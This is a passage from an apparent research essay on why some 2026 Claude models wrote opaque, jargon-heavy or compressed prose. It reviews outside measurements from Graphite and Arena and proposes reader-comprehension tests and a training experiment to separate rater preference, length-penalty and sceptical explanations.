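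Opus 5 followed on July 24. In its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Opus 5 doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026) reports that Anthropic later acknowledged users' concerns about how the model communicated.

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. Reviewing it for the publication Every in *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recalled that the first Fable had been slow and "hard to understand", and had felt like a tool for only the keenest AI users. They called the new version different, faster and more powerful. But according to Tabbit, a website that summarises Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic warns that the model's sentences may be longer and its paragraphs tighter. Anthropic also supplies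 an instruction for removing "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a literal phrase would do.

Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Fable 5.2 in November.

### Shorthand in answers and in reasoning

In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the company is fairly specific about where the hard prose turns up. It appears in long conversations and in agentic work, where the model may run programs and search files many times before it reports back. The resulting text can contain chains of arrows, deep technical detail, overly technical phrasing and "references to thinking the user never saw". An invented example would be:

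> Stale token → retry loop → gate re-pinned, both paths green.

A plain version might be: "The login had expired, so the program kept trying to connect. I restored the check that prevents this, and both tests now pass." The original is compressed shorthand, about a third as long. It also contains jargon, since the model uses "gate" in a sense that readers have no way to know.

Anthropic suggests that developers add an instruction to prevent this. Under it, the model may write terse notes while it works, but must write the final summary for a reader who saw none of them, using complete sentences, spelling out terms and avoiding "labels you made up earlier". It should choose clarity over brevity if it can't have both. Anthropic says that this reduces the problem but doesn't say by how much. If the instruction works, Fable 5 was able to write plainly but didn't by default.

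This account is close to Henderson's suggestion that a model's reasoning language leaks into its answers. It is harder to reconcile with a simple pressure for brevity, because Anthropic says that without guidance Fable 5 also tends to explain causes at length and survey options it won't pursue. A model trained to save every possible token should not do that. It could still have learned to compress each statement while making too many of them, which would explain why users called the same models both wordy and cryptic.

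In its system card, Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. Anthropic confirmed when it announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that they are the same underlying model, so the description probably applies to both.

This statement is not evidence that Fable 5's answers were hard to read, because a model could reason in dense shorthand and still state its conclusions in plain English. Users see only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't have been complaining about the full reasoning. Dense reasoning and hard-to-read answers did appear in the same model, as we would expect if Henderson is right, but both could also come from a shared cause, such as more training on coding. The summaries may have made the answers harder to follow, since a label could appear in the full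 reasoning, be left out of the summary and then appear unexplained in the answer.

Unexplained terms were a problem before 2026, and at other companies besides Anthropic. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said the reasoning version gave clearer answers than its predecessor, with less jargon and fewer undefined terms.

### Clearer prose from more capable models

Anthropic presented clearer writing as one of the improvements in Opus 5.5. Oberoi quotes an early tester, an engineer at Ramp, who wrote that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been their biggest frustration with frontier models, and that Opus 5.5 fixed it. Another tester, at the Chicago Trading Company, found its writing easier to follow than that of Opus 5. Anthropic chose which testers to quote, so these comments are better evidence of what the company thought customers wanted than of how readers in general reacted.

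Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model explains code changes in plain language, and that its reports on agentic work state plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. Explanations and reports of this kind had been a problem with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that Sonnet 5.5, like Opus 5.5, writes more clearly than the previous generation. Anthropic is describing products it sells, but its claims about Opus agree with the drop in density that Clark and colleagues measured.

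The clearer models were also more capable. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 on many tests. Fable 5.1 had improved on Fable 5 in coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

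A model can therefore be capable without being opaque. There may still be some trade-off between legibility and capability, like the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found. Opus 5.5 might have scored a little higher if Anthropic had ignored its prose, but outsiders have no such version to compare it with.

The new models also used fewer tokens. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5, and that Sonnet 5.5 typically needs far fewer than its predecessor. Oberoi reports that Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 in one tester's audit of a large program. The models could save tokens without becoming harder to read because most of the tokens in agentic work go on reasoning, running programs and correcting mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes can save thousands of tokens without shortening its final report.

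This leaves the no-reader explanation possible, but suggests that any harm from a length penalty depends on which text the penalty covers. For example, a developer could penalize the length of the model's reasoning but not of its final answer, or reward clear reports separately. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did either.

Reports remained a concern after September. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice on final reports, approvals and early stopping, among other things. Companies write such advice for many reasons, so the guide alone doesn't show that Fable 5.2's reports were hard to follow.

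### What Graphite and Arena measured

Outsiders have measured the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in several ways. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared articles by ten models with articles people wrote on the same 9,974 topics before ChatGPT existed. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) reports that Arena, the website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, analysed answers the models gave its visitors in August and September.

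| Measure | Measured by | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human word choice | Graphite | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Mannered prose, relative to human articles | Graphite | about 2.5 times | about 1.6 times |
| Words and phrases it overuses | Graphite | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Arena | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | Arena | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Average sentence length | Arena | 12.14 words | 10.03 words |
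| Average answer length | Arena | 453 words | 481 words |

The figures for word choice come from *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). They compare how often the models and people used each word, so a lower figure means the model's word choice is closer to people's. Druck reports that the score for mannered prose fell by 37% to about 1.6 times the human score, which implies that Opus 5's score was about 2.5 times the human one.

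Of these results, the drop in mannered prose matters most for readability, because readers have to work out what a metaphor stands for. But it relies on an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, which scored articles on 1,000 of the topics from 0 to 100 for how mannered they were. Some AI judges favour their own phrasing, but Opus 5 rated its own articles as more mannered than its successor's, so such a bias would have made the drop look smaller than it was. A greater worry is that no people rated the articles, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 recognises the same flourishes that trouble human readers.

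The count of overused words and phrases is weak evidence about jargon. Graphite counted an expression as overused if it passed a frequency threshold and occurred at least twice as often in the model's articles as in the human ones. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as people did, "adds another layer" 27 times and "dependable" 23 times. Readers may be tired of these expressions, but they understand them. A label that a model makes up for a single coding task would be too rare to count. Graphite also studied articles, not reports on agentic work, so it couldn't have detected the fault that programmers complained about most.

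New mannerisms replaced some of the old ones. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. This may be why the number of overused expressions fell by only 4% even though overall word choice became noticeably more human.

The word choice of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 8% further from human writing than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score for mannered prose was only about 1.2 times the human score, lower than that of Opus 5.5. So a model's word choice can become less human without its prose becoming more mannered. Neither measure shows whether readers understood the text.

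Arena counted 12 features and found that 10 had moved in the direction it considers an improvement. Opus 5.5 wrote shorter sentences than Opus 5, with about 100 per 1,000 words compared with about 82. Shorter sentences are usually easier to read, but punctuation may account for the change. Opus 5.5 also used about 19 fewer em dashes and semicolons per 1,000 words. Replacing most of them with full stops would have shortened its sentences without making its explanations any simpler. This can't be exactly what happened, because dashes often come in pairs around an aside, but the averages are consistent with something close to it.

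Changes in style between releases can come from training or from the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model in its chat app before each conversation. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the instructions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had to write reports and technical explanations in prose, with any lists worked into the sentences instead of bulleted. Fable 5.1 could use lists where they made the text clearer. Putting every list into a paragraph can easily make a complicated explanation dense, so any improvement that app users noticed may have come partly from the new instructions. Graphite gave every model the same prompt, as Franzen notes, so its results are less likely to reflect differences in instructions.

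### How a hard-to-read model could win votes

Fable 5 reportedly led Arena's text ranking while users were calling its prose unreadable. Visitors to Arena choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. If people dislike opaque answers, a model known for them should not come first.

A model doesn't need a large majority of votes to rank first, however. Arena bases its scores on the Bradley–Terry formula, and a model 20 points ahead of its nearest rival on Arena's scale should win only about 53% of their comparisons.

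Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that jargon put Fable 5 at the top of Arena's rankings. The raters usually rejected jargon in answers to questions from the same website. Arena's voters don't have to explain their choices, so they may be more likely to mistake dense prose for expertise, as the rater explanation would predict.

Arena's style-controlled rankings can't settle the matter. They add a term for visible differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

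$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, $x$ measures features such as an answer's length and its number of headings, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of those features on voters. If voters like long answers, the adjustment stops a model from gaining strength by writing more. Jargon is not one of the measured features, so any effect it has on a model's votes mostly remains in $s$. A model could therefore still lead with style control because it sounds learned, though not because of its answers' length or headings.

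Voters may also have chosen Fable 5's answers because they were right, despite how they were written. Suppose that Fable 5 alone answers correctly in 25% of comparisons, its rival alone does so in 10%, and in the other 65% the two are equally good. Suppose too that voters choose the correct answer 90% of the time when only one is correct, and choose Fable 5 only 45% of the time when the answers are equally good, because the rival is clearer. Fable 5's overall share of the votes is then

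$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.10 \times 0.1 + 0.65 \times 0.45 \approx 0.53$$

These figures are invented, but they produce the same result as a 20-point lead. The model comes first even though voters dislike its prose.

Chat voters and programmers may simply have been reading different kinds of text. Someone who asks about stale bread on Arena gets a fairly short answer, and Fable 5 has had little reason to invent labels because it hasn't done any long work beforehand. A programmer who returns after several hours gets a report full of terms the model coined in the meantime. This fits Anthropic's statement that the problem arises mainly in long or agentic conversations. It can't be the full explanation, because Clark and colleagues found dense features in ordinary chat too, but those features (lively verbs, missing "that"s, unusual word pairs) are much easier to cope with than an undefined label.

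Fable 5 also came first in Agent Arena, which ranks models on long tasks that users submit. These conditions were much closer to those in which people complained. But Agent Arena ranks models by an estimate of how far their outcomes exceed the average model's, not by how often they win a direct vote. A model can therefore do well by completing the work even if its account of it is hard to follow.

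People may not always have known which model they were judging. Anthropic's safeguards could pass requests on certain subjects, such as cybersecurity, to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. Requests about guitars or first dogs would rarely have triggered the safeguards, so this affects technical rankings more than judgments of everyday chat.

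### Possible causes

Anthropic hasn't disclosed what made Fable 5's answers hard to follow or how it made the later models clearer. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's training data included text generated by other models, so Opus 5 could have picked up some habits by imitation, but this doesn't show which habits or where they began. One forum user made the reasonable guess that too much reinforcement learning on coding was to blame.

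The no-reader explanation best fits the arrow chains and invented labels. They appear after long stretches of work in which the model writes mainly for itself, and raters seem unlikely to reward them. But Sonnet 5.5 became clearer while getting much better at agentic coding. If training on checkable tasks caused the shorthand, developers can evidently offset it without giving up the gains.

The mannered prose that Graphite measured more plausibly comes from raters' tastes than from a need to save words, since metaphor and flourish generally don't save any. Vocabulary built up during long tasks can't explain it either. The models Graphite tested wrote articles from a single prompt, with no coding beforehand, and Opus 5 still scored about 2.5 times as high as the human writers for mannered prose. Anthropic may therefore have had to correct two separate faults, shorthand in agentic reports and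 flourish in ordinary writing.

Sceptics can point out that the prose improved within about 15 weeks of Fable 5's release, as they would expect of a company with dissatisfied customers, but the improvement followed a public outcry. If preference training reliably favoured clear answers in all kinds of work, Fable 5 should not have needed special instructions to write a readable report four days after its release. Preference training may well have favoured clarity in short chats but had little effect on long coding sessions, particularly if few of the comparisons came from those sessions.

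## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Graphite and Arena counted phrases and punctuation in Claude Opus 5.5's writing, but neither tested whether readers understood it better than Opus 5's. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would have to measure readers' understanding as well as features of the text, and train one model on several different rewards.

### What measures of text can detect

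Readability formulas are the cheapest measure. The Flesch formula uses only the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{Flesch score} = 206.8 - 1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text, and scores from 60 to 70 usually count as plain English. The table shows the formula's scores for the four answers about stale bread, along with rough counts of unfamiliar terms and checkable claims. Each part of a hyphenated word counts as a separate word.

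| Answer | Flesch score | Terms a baker may not know | Checkable claims | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Decorative jargon | −28 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Vague | 49 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Compressed shorthand | 60 | 1 | 8 | 40 |

The formula correctly rates the jargon answer as very hard, but it rates the shorthand as easier than the vague answer and just within the range of plain English. Leaving out verbs and linking words shortens sentences, which raises the score. A model trained under a length penalty could therefore become harder to read while its readability score improved.

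Other measures depend on how rare the words are. The Dale–Chall formula combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list of about 3,000 familiar ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to text that language models had compressed into abbreviations, symbols and fragments of several languages. The text scored 16.70, and 80% of its words counted as difficult. A score of 10 already indicates the reading level of a college graduate. But a measure of word rarity can't detect common words used in unfamiliar senses, such as those in "load-bearing pinned gate".

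Counting undefined terms comes closer to measuring jargon, but someone has to decide what the intended reader knows. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) left this to readers from scientific fields outside computer science, who marked the sentences they found hard and the words they found complex. Researchers could have readers mark a model's answer the same way, then count the marked terms that the answer never explains. This count would miss words that readers wrongly think they know. For example, a baker might think "crumb compliance" refers to food regulations and not mark it.

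The number of checkable claims per hundred words separates vagueness from shorthand, with 3 for vague text and 40 for shorthand. People divide sentences into claims differently, so at least two people should count independently. False claims count as much as true ones, so an answer full of invented statistics would look informative. A higher count isn't always better, because shorthand is so dense that it is hard to read.

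Combining such measures into a single score would hide the effect in question here. An answer that readers trusted but did not understand would get a middling score, the same as an answer that was mediocre in both respects. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) proposes a combined score for health texts, because automatic measures don't fully capture how simple people find a text. The score would include text features and human feedback on qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. It may suit a hospital choosing a leaflet.

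### What current benchmarks measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a style benchmark called AA-PersonalityBench. The company's *AI Model Evaluations* describes the benchmark as measuring how models communicate, not whether they are correct. The benchmark groups 30 judged traits into 8 indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.1*, each index averages a model's standardised ratings on the relevant traits, then ranks that average from 1 to 100 against those of all other models. One index covers filler and generic language, and another covers writing that is "Well-structured, scannable, answer-first".

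These indexes could help identify vague or badly organised answers. But because the scores are ranks, they can't show whether models in general are becoming harder to read. If every model became more opaque to the same degree, the ranks wouldn't change. The dataset is also private, so outsiders can't test how well human readers understand the same answers.

Some scoring rules could encourage opaque writing if developers trained models on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two examples:

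- In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, AI judges compare two outputs and pick the one that is "more professionally presented". This is only part of the grade, and it may mostly reflect layout, but it is a judgement of appearance.
- In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, an AI judge checks each reply against a list of criteria that doctors wrote. The headline score then falls by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and rises at the same rate for shorter replies.

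Under the HealthBench rule, a model that cut a reply from 3,000 to 2,000 characters would gain about 6 points if the reply still met the same criteria. Cutting explanations of medical terms would raise the score as much as cutting the same amount of repetition, unless the doctors' criteria required those explanations.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) is a toolkit for examining both preference data and models. It uses AI annotators to measure which personality traits a set of human choices encourages. With a suitable definition of jargon, developers could use it to check whether technical answers tend to be preferred in their own data, but not whether the people who chose those answers understood them.

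### Expertise ratings followed by a quiz

Researchers could compare apparent intelligence with usefulness by giving each reader either a plain or a jargon-filled version of an answer. The reader would rate how knowledgeable the writer seems, then take a quiz or do a task that requires the answer. For the bread answers, a quiz question might be "Which loaf will be nicer to eat tomorrow, one kept in a cupboard or one kept at 4 °C?" The rating should come first, because trying to use an explanation can change how good it seems.

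The rater explanation holds only if jargon raises the expertise rating without raising the quiz score. If jargon raises both, readers have good reason to be impressed. If it lowers both, that supports the sceptical view.

Quiz scores need a baseline from people who answer the questions without reading anything. If a share $c$ of their answers are correct, and readers get a share $s$ right, the benefit of reading is

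$$\text{comprehension gain} = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Suppose people get 60% right without reading an answer, 90% after the plain version and 70% after the jargon version. The gains are 0.75 and 0.25 of the possible improvement, so readers learned three times as much from the plain version, although the raw scores differ by only 20 points.

A badly designed quiz can measure prior knowledge or word matching instead of comprehension. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025) guarded against both by selecting medical texts that readers would know little about and writing questions in language that appeared in neither the original nor the simplified texts. The question about loaves follows the same rule on wording, since none of the bread answers mentions a cupboard or a temperature.

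A quiz can also end up testing memory, so researchers should let readers keep the answer in front of them, as a chatbot's users can. They should also record how long readers take, because some would eventually work out the jargon version, and the extra time it takes is one of its drawbacks.

### Plain rewrites

Quiz scores show that an answer is opaque but not why. To find out, someone who knows the subject lists the answer's claims, then rewrites it for the intended reader without adding or dropping any. A second expert, who hasn't seen the original, lists the claims in the rewrite. Researchers then compare the two lists and the lengths of the two versions:

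| Result of the rewrite | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The same claims in about the same space | Decorative jargon |
| The same claims, but in a much longer text | Compressed shorthand |
| Few checkable claims in either version | Vagueness |

For example, the made-up report "Stale token → retry loop → gate re-pinned, both paths green" roughly tripled in length when rewritten in plain words, so it was mainly shorthand. Real answers often mix these faults, so researchers should classify passages rather than whole answers.

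The second list of claims shows whether the rewrite lost precision. If the rewriter replaces "atrial fibrillation" with "irregular heartbeat", the second expert will record a broader claim than the first did. The original term therefore added precision, even if the reader didn't know what it meant.

Invented labels cause a different problem, because a rewriter who has to guess what "gate" means may add content that the original did not convey. Giving the rewriter the full record of the model's work reduces the guessing, and if a label still makes no sense, researchers can mark it as meaningless. Length comparisons also depend on how often a term recurs. Defining "retrogradation" would noticeably lengthen a three-sentence answer but barely change the length of a 20-page report that uses the word throughout.

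Language models could produce the rewrites cheaply, but they may change the content as well, so people would still have to check the claims.

### Planted errors

Under the rater explanation, jargon also hides mistakes. Researchers can test this by writing a plain and a jargon version of an answer, then adding the same error to a copy of each. Each reader sees one of the four texts on a given topic and decides whether it contains a mistake. The researchers would know what the mistake was, and it would be the same in both styles. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the models made the mistakes themselves, and these could differ between the simple and complex answers.

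The score has to take account of false alarms. These invented figures show why:

| Version | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Jargon | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

Readers catch almost as many errors in the jargon version, but mainly because they are more suspicious of everything written that way. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones falls by more than half. A study that used only wrong answers would have found almost no effect.

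Researchers should plant errors that an attentive reader can detect, such as a contradiction between two sentences, or provide a reference page that contains the right fact. If readers would miss an error even in the plain answer, the test can't show whether jargon hides it. For example, many bakers would believe a plain answer that wrongly said cold slows staling, since people put bread in the fridge for that reason. Readers also need a realistic time limit, because with an hour per answer they could look up every term.

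### Preferences before and after a question

One test should use comparisons, because preference training does. Readers choose between a plain answer and one full of jargon with the same content, answer a question that requires that content, and then choose again. The score is the change in the share of readers who choose the jargon version.

If that share falls from 55% to 40%, some readers apparently chose the jargon answer for its appearance and changed their minds when they tried to use it. If it stays at 55%, readers may have valued something the question did not test, such as a term they could look up. A share well below 50% from the start would support the sceptical view, and the second choice would matter less.

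The study should include a group that chooses twice without answering a question, which Cruz and Lombrozo's similar experiments lacked. It should also have some readers choose only once, after the question, because people may repeat their first choice to appear consistent.

### How many comparisons the tests need

Detecting a slight preference for jargon takes a large study. To test whether readers choose jargon more or less than half the time, the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

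$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the true share of jargon choices. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no preference, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting the preference if it exists.

According to the formula, a study needs about 1,010 comparisons to reliably detect a preference as small as the 54.4% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models' training data. With 100 comparisons, it can reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more. Their controlled test had fewer than 100 usable pairs, too few to detect a slight preference for jargon. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus* has the same limitation, since it collected 92 comparative judgements on each of its questions.

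The calculation assumes that every comparison is independent. Three votes on one pair don't count as three pairs, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges $m$ pairs and any two of those judgements have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is only 0.05, the study needs 1.95 times as many judgements, or about 1,970 instead of 1,010. Collecting several judgements of the same question requires a further, similar correction.

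Comparing two groups takes even more people. To show that lay readers choose jargon 54.4% of the time and experts 50%, researchers would need about 2,020 independent comparisons from each group. Asking the same people to choose before and after a question takes fewer. If the share choosing jargon fell from 54.4% to 50%, and a fifth of the readers changed their choice in either direction, about 810 readers would be enough.

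### Training on what readers understand

Developers could use some of these tests as rewards. Several projects from 2026 do something similar, though they generally use a formula or a model instead of a human reader.

*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to rewrite difficult Russian for learners at the lower levels of the European scale of language proficiency (A1, A2 and B1). The rewritten text has to meet the criteria for the learner's level and keep the original's core meaning. These criteria describe the text, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that a learner will understand it. The passages averaged about 24 words, which is too short to test whether a long explanation is coherent.

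*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to rewarding comprehension. It scores a model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside "simulator", such as a user or a program, can use it to predict what the model will do. If a model refuses any request containing the word "bomb", explaining that rule would score well, even though the rule is a poor one. Merely sounding expert would not raise the score. But if the simulator is another language model, the explanation only has to be clear to a language model.

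In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use a similar idea to measure reasoning text rather than to reward it. They gave a weak model longer and longer portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak model then solved the problem. They call the average success rate "transfer utility". Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39), and differences in length did not explain this.

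The pattern has exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the three most accurate models and came first out of 12 for transfer utility, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, came 11th. Shorter reasoning wasn't always more usable either. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and came seventh, while a model that averaged 5,716 came second. The scores of open reward models barely correlated with transfer utility, so training on those scores would probably not make reasoning more usable.

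This method also shows how a comprehension reward could go wrong. Reasoning that states the answer in its first line would help the weak model succeed without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how evenly the gains were spread and checked that the rankings were similar when they left out portions that already contained the answer. For the same reason, a quiz for people should include questions that readers can't answer by copying the conclusion, such as what would happen to the bread under different conditions.

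### A training experiment

The tests on readers can show what people like and understand, but only a training experiment can show what those preferences do to a model. It should start from one open model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. All versions would then train on the same questions, which should call for an explanation and also have a final answer that a program can check. Each version would receive one of these rewards:

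- **Lay ratings of expertise.** Non-experts rate how knowledgeable the writer seems.
- **Lay preference.** Non-experts choose the better answer, as in ordinary RLHF.
- **Expert ratings of usefulness.** Specialists rate how useful the answer would be to a non-expert.
- **Quiz scores.** Non-experts read the answer and take a quiz.
- **Correctness.** A program checks the final answer and ignores the explanation.

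The lay preference reward is essential for testing the rater explanation, which is that people's ordinary preferences teach models to sound expert. If jargon increased only under expertise ratings, that would show only that a model can learn to sound expert when rewarded for it.

Running each reward with and without a length penalty gives ten arms. Three runs of each, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, would make 30 runs. Three is a bare minimum, because their runs without either penalty ended with completely different habits from one another.

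People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so all the rewards except correctness need a reward model. Each reward model should learn from the same number of human judgements, and researchers should report how well it predicts new ones. Otherwise, an arm could fail because its reward model was inaccurate rather than because of what people wanted. Researchers should also put all the rewards on a common scale, so that the length and drift penalties carry the same weight in every arm.

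At the start and at perhaps five later points, new readers who had no part in the training would take the four tests on the model's answers. Some rewards change a model faster than others, so it is fairer to compare arms at equal distances from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than after equal numbers of training steps. Several measurements would also show whether jargon keeps increasing or levels off. The three views make these predictions:

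| Reward | Length penalty | Rater explanation | No-reader explanation | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay ratings of expertise | With or without | Much more decorative jargon | No more shorthand | Little change, because clear writers seem intelligent |
| Lay preference | With or without | More decorative jargon, lower quiz scores | No more shorthand | Less jargon, higher quiz scores |
| Expert ratings of usefulness | With or without | Little decorative jargon | No more shorthand | Higher quiz scores |
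| Quiz scores | With or without | Higher quiz scores | Higher quiz scores | Higher quiz scores |
| Correctness | Without | No more decorative jargon | Wording drifts in no fixed direction | No prediction |
| Correctness | With | No more decorative jargon | Much more shorthand, lower quiz scores | No prediction |

Under all three explanations, training on quiz scores should improve comprehension. If it doesn't, the experiment is flawed, most likely in the reward model. The no-reader explanation makes its least definite prediction about expertise ratings, because someone can rate a writer as knowledgeable without understanding the text. *Superhuman articulacy as an LLM safety target* proposes that well-informed judges give a model little incentive to explain its terms. If so, training on ratings from experts could make the prose harder for everyone else.

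The rater explanation would fail if training on lay raters' preferences did not increase decorative jargon, even on questions the raters could not check. It would also be evidence against this explanation if training on correctness increased jargon just as much, because no judge would have rewarded that jargon. If jargon increased only when models were trained on ratings of how expert their answers seemed, then training a model to seem intelligent would make it use jargon, but ordinary preference training would not.

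The no-reader explanation would be wrong if training for correctness with a length penalty made answers much shorter and new readers still understood them as well as before. If shorthand increased just as much in training on lay readers' preferences, the lack of a reader could not be its main cause. Two more sets of runs could apply the length penalty, one to the reasoning only and the other to the answer only. If penalising only the reasoning made the answers harder to follow, that would support Henderson's suggestion that the language a model uses in its reasoning carries over into its answers.

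The sceptical view would fail if training on lay preferences lowered quiz scores on ordinary questions while the answers remained equally accurate. If scores fell only on questions that the model could not answer, sceptics would only have to narrow their claim to say that preference training favours clarity except when the model has no explanation to give, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's ratings suggest. Sceptics make no prediction about training for correctness alone, but they should expect a later round of preference training to make the resulting prose clear again, which researchers could test by adding one.

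More than one explanation could be partly right. Training on lay readers' preferences might increase jargon, while training for correct answers might increase shorthand. Fixing one problem might then not fix the other.

### Choices that can spoil the result

The readers have to match the people the answers are for. Specialists can judge whether a claim is right, but they may not notice a term that would stop a lay reader, so they should check the claims but not take the quizzes. Lay readers also differ in what they know. A nurse and a carpenter may both be non-experts on bread, but the nurse will know more about blood pressure. Researchers should therefore record what each reader already knows about the topic instead of relying on their general education.

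Using AI models instead of people as readers would be much cheaper, but could hide the effect entirely. Zhu and colleagues gave university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro multiple-choice questions about ten long passages. The students' accuracy fell when they read compressed versions instead of the originals, but Gemini's stayed high. The compressed versions did have much higher perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For one Llama model, it rose from about 10 on the originals to 177 on the compressed versions, but only to 11 on ordinary summaries.

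Using a model from a different company as the reader wouldn't necessarily solve this. On a larger set of questions, GPT-5.4 answered 94.4% correctly from the original passages and 90.7% from versions that a Claude model had compressed. Its accuracy fell much further, to 70.6%, on versions by Kimi, so some compressed text confuses other models. A weak model like those Roytburg and colleagues used would be a stricter reader, but it wouldn't necessarily read more like a human. It might recognise "retrogradation" but fail at a simple calculation that any baker could do.

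Researchers who use an AI judge anyway should first compare it with people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, where the judge assessed whether models behave in ways that help or harm users. The experts' majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance would have produced agreement in about half, and correcting for that gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge of clarity should be compared with readers' quiz scores rather than with experts' opinions of how clear a text is.

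The choice of topics can bias the comparison. A model that avoids all technical terms will do best if every question has a good answer in everyday words, while a model that uses jargon freely may look better than it should if many questions require a technical term. The experiment should include both kinds of question and report their results separately. Where a term is necessary, the quiz should test whether the reader can use it. For instance, after reading about a heart condition, a patient might have to pick out the right leaflet from several with similar names.

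Raters who know what the study is about will look for jargon and may mark it down more than they normally would, so the instructions shouldn't mention jargon, and some pairs of answers should differ in tone or length instead. Afterwards, researchers can ask raters what they thought the study was testing and separately analyse the ratings from those who guessed correctly. Rewriters and people who count claims shouldn't know which reward produced an answer, since someone expecting decorative jargon can easily decide that a borderline term adds nothing.
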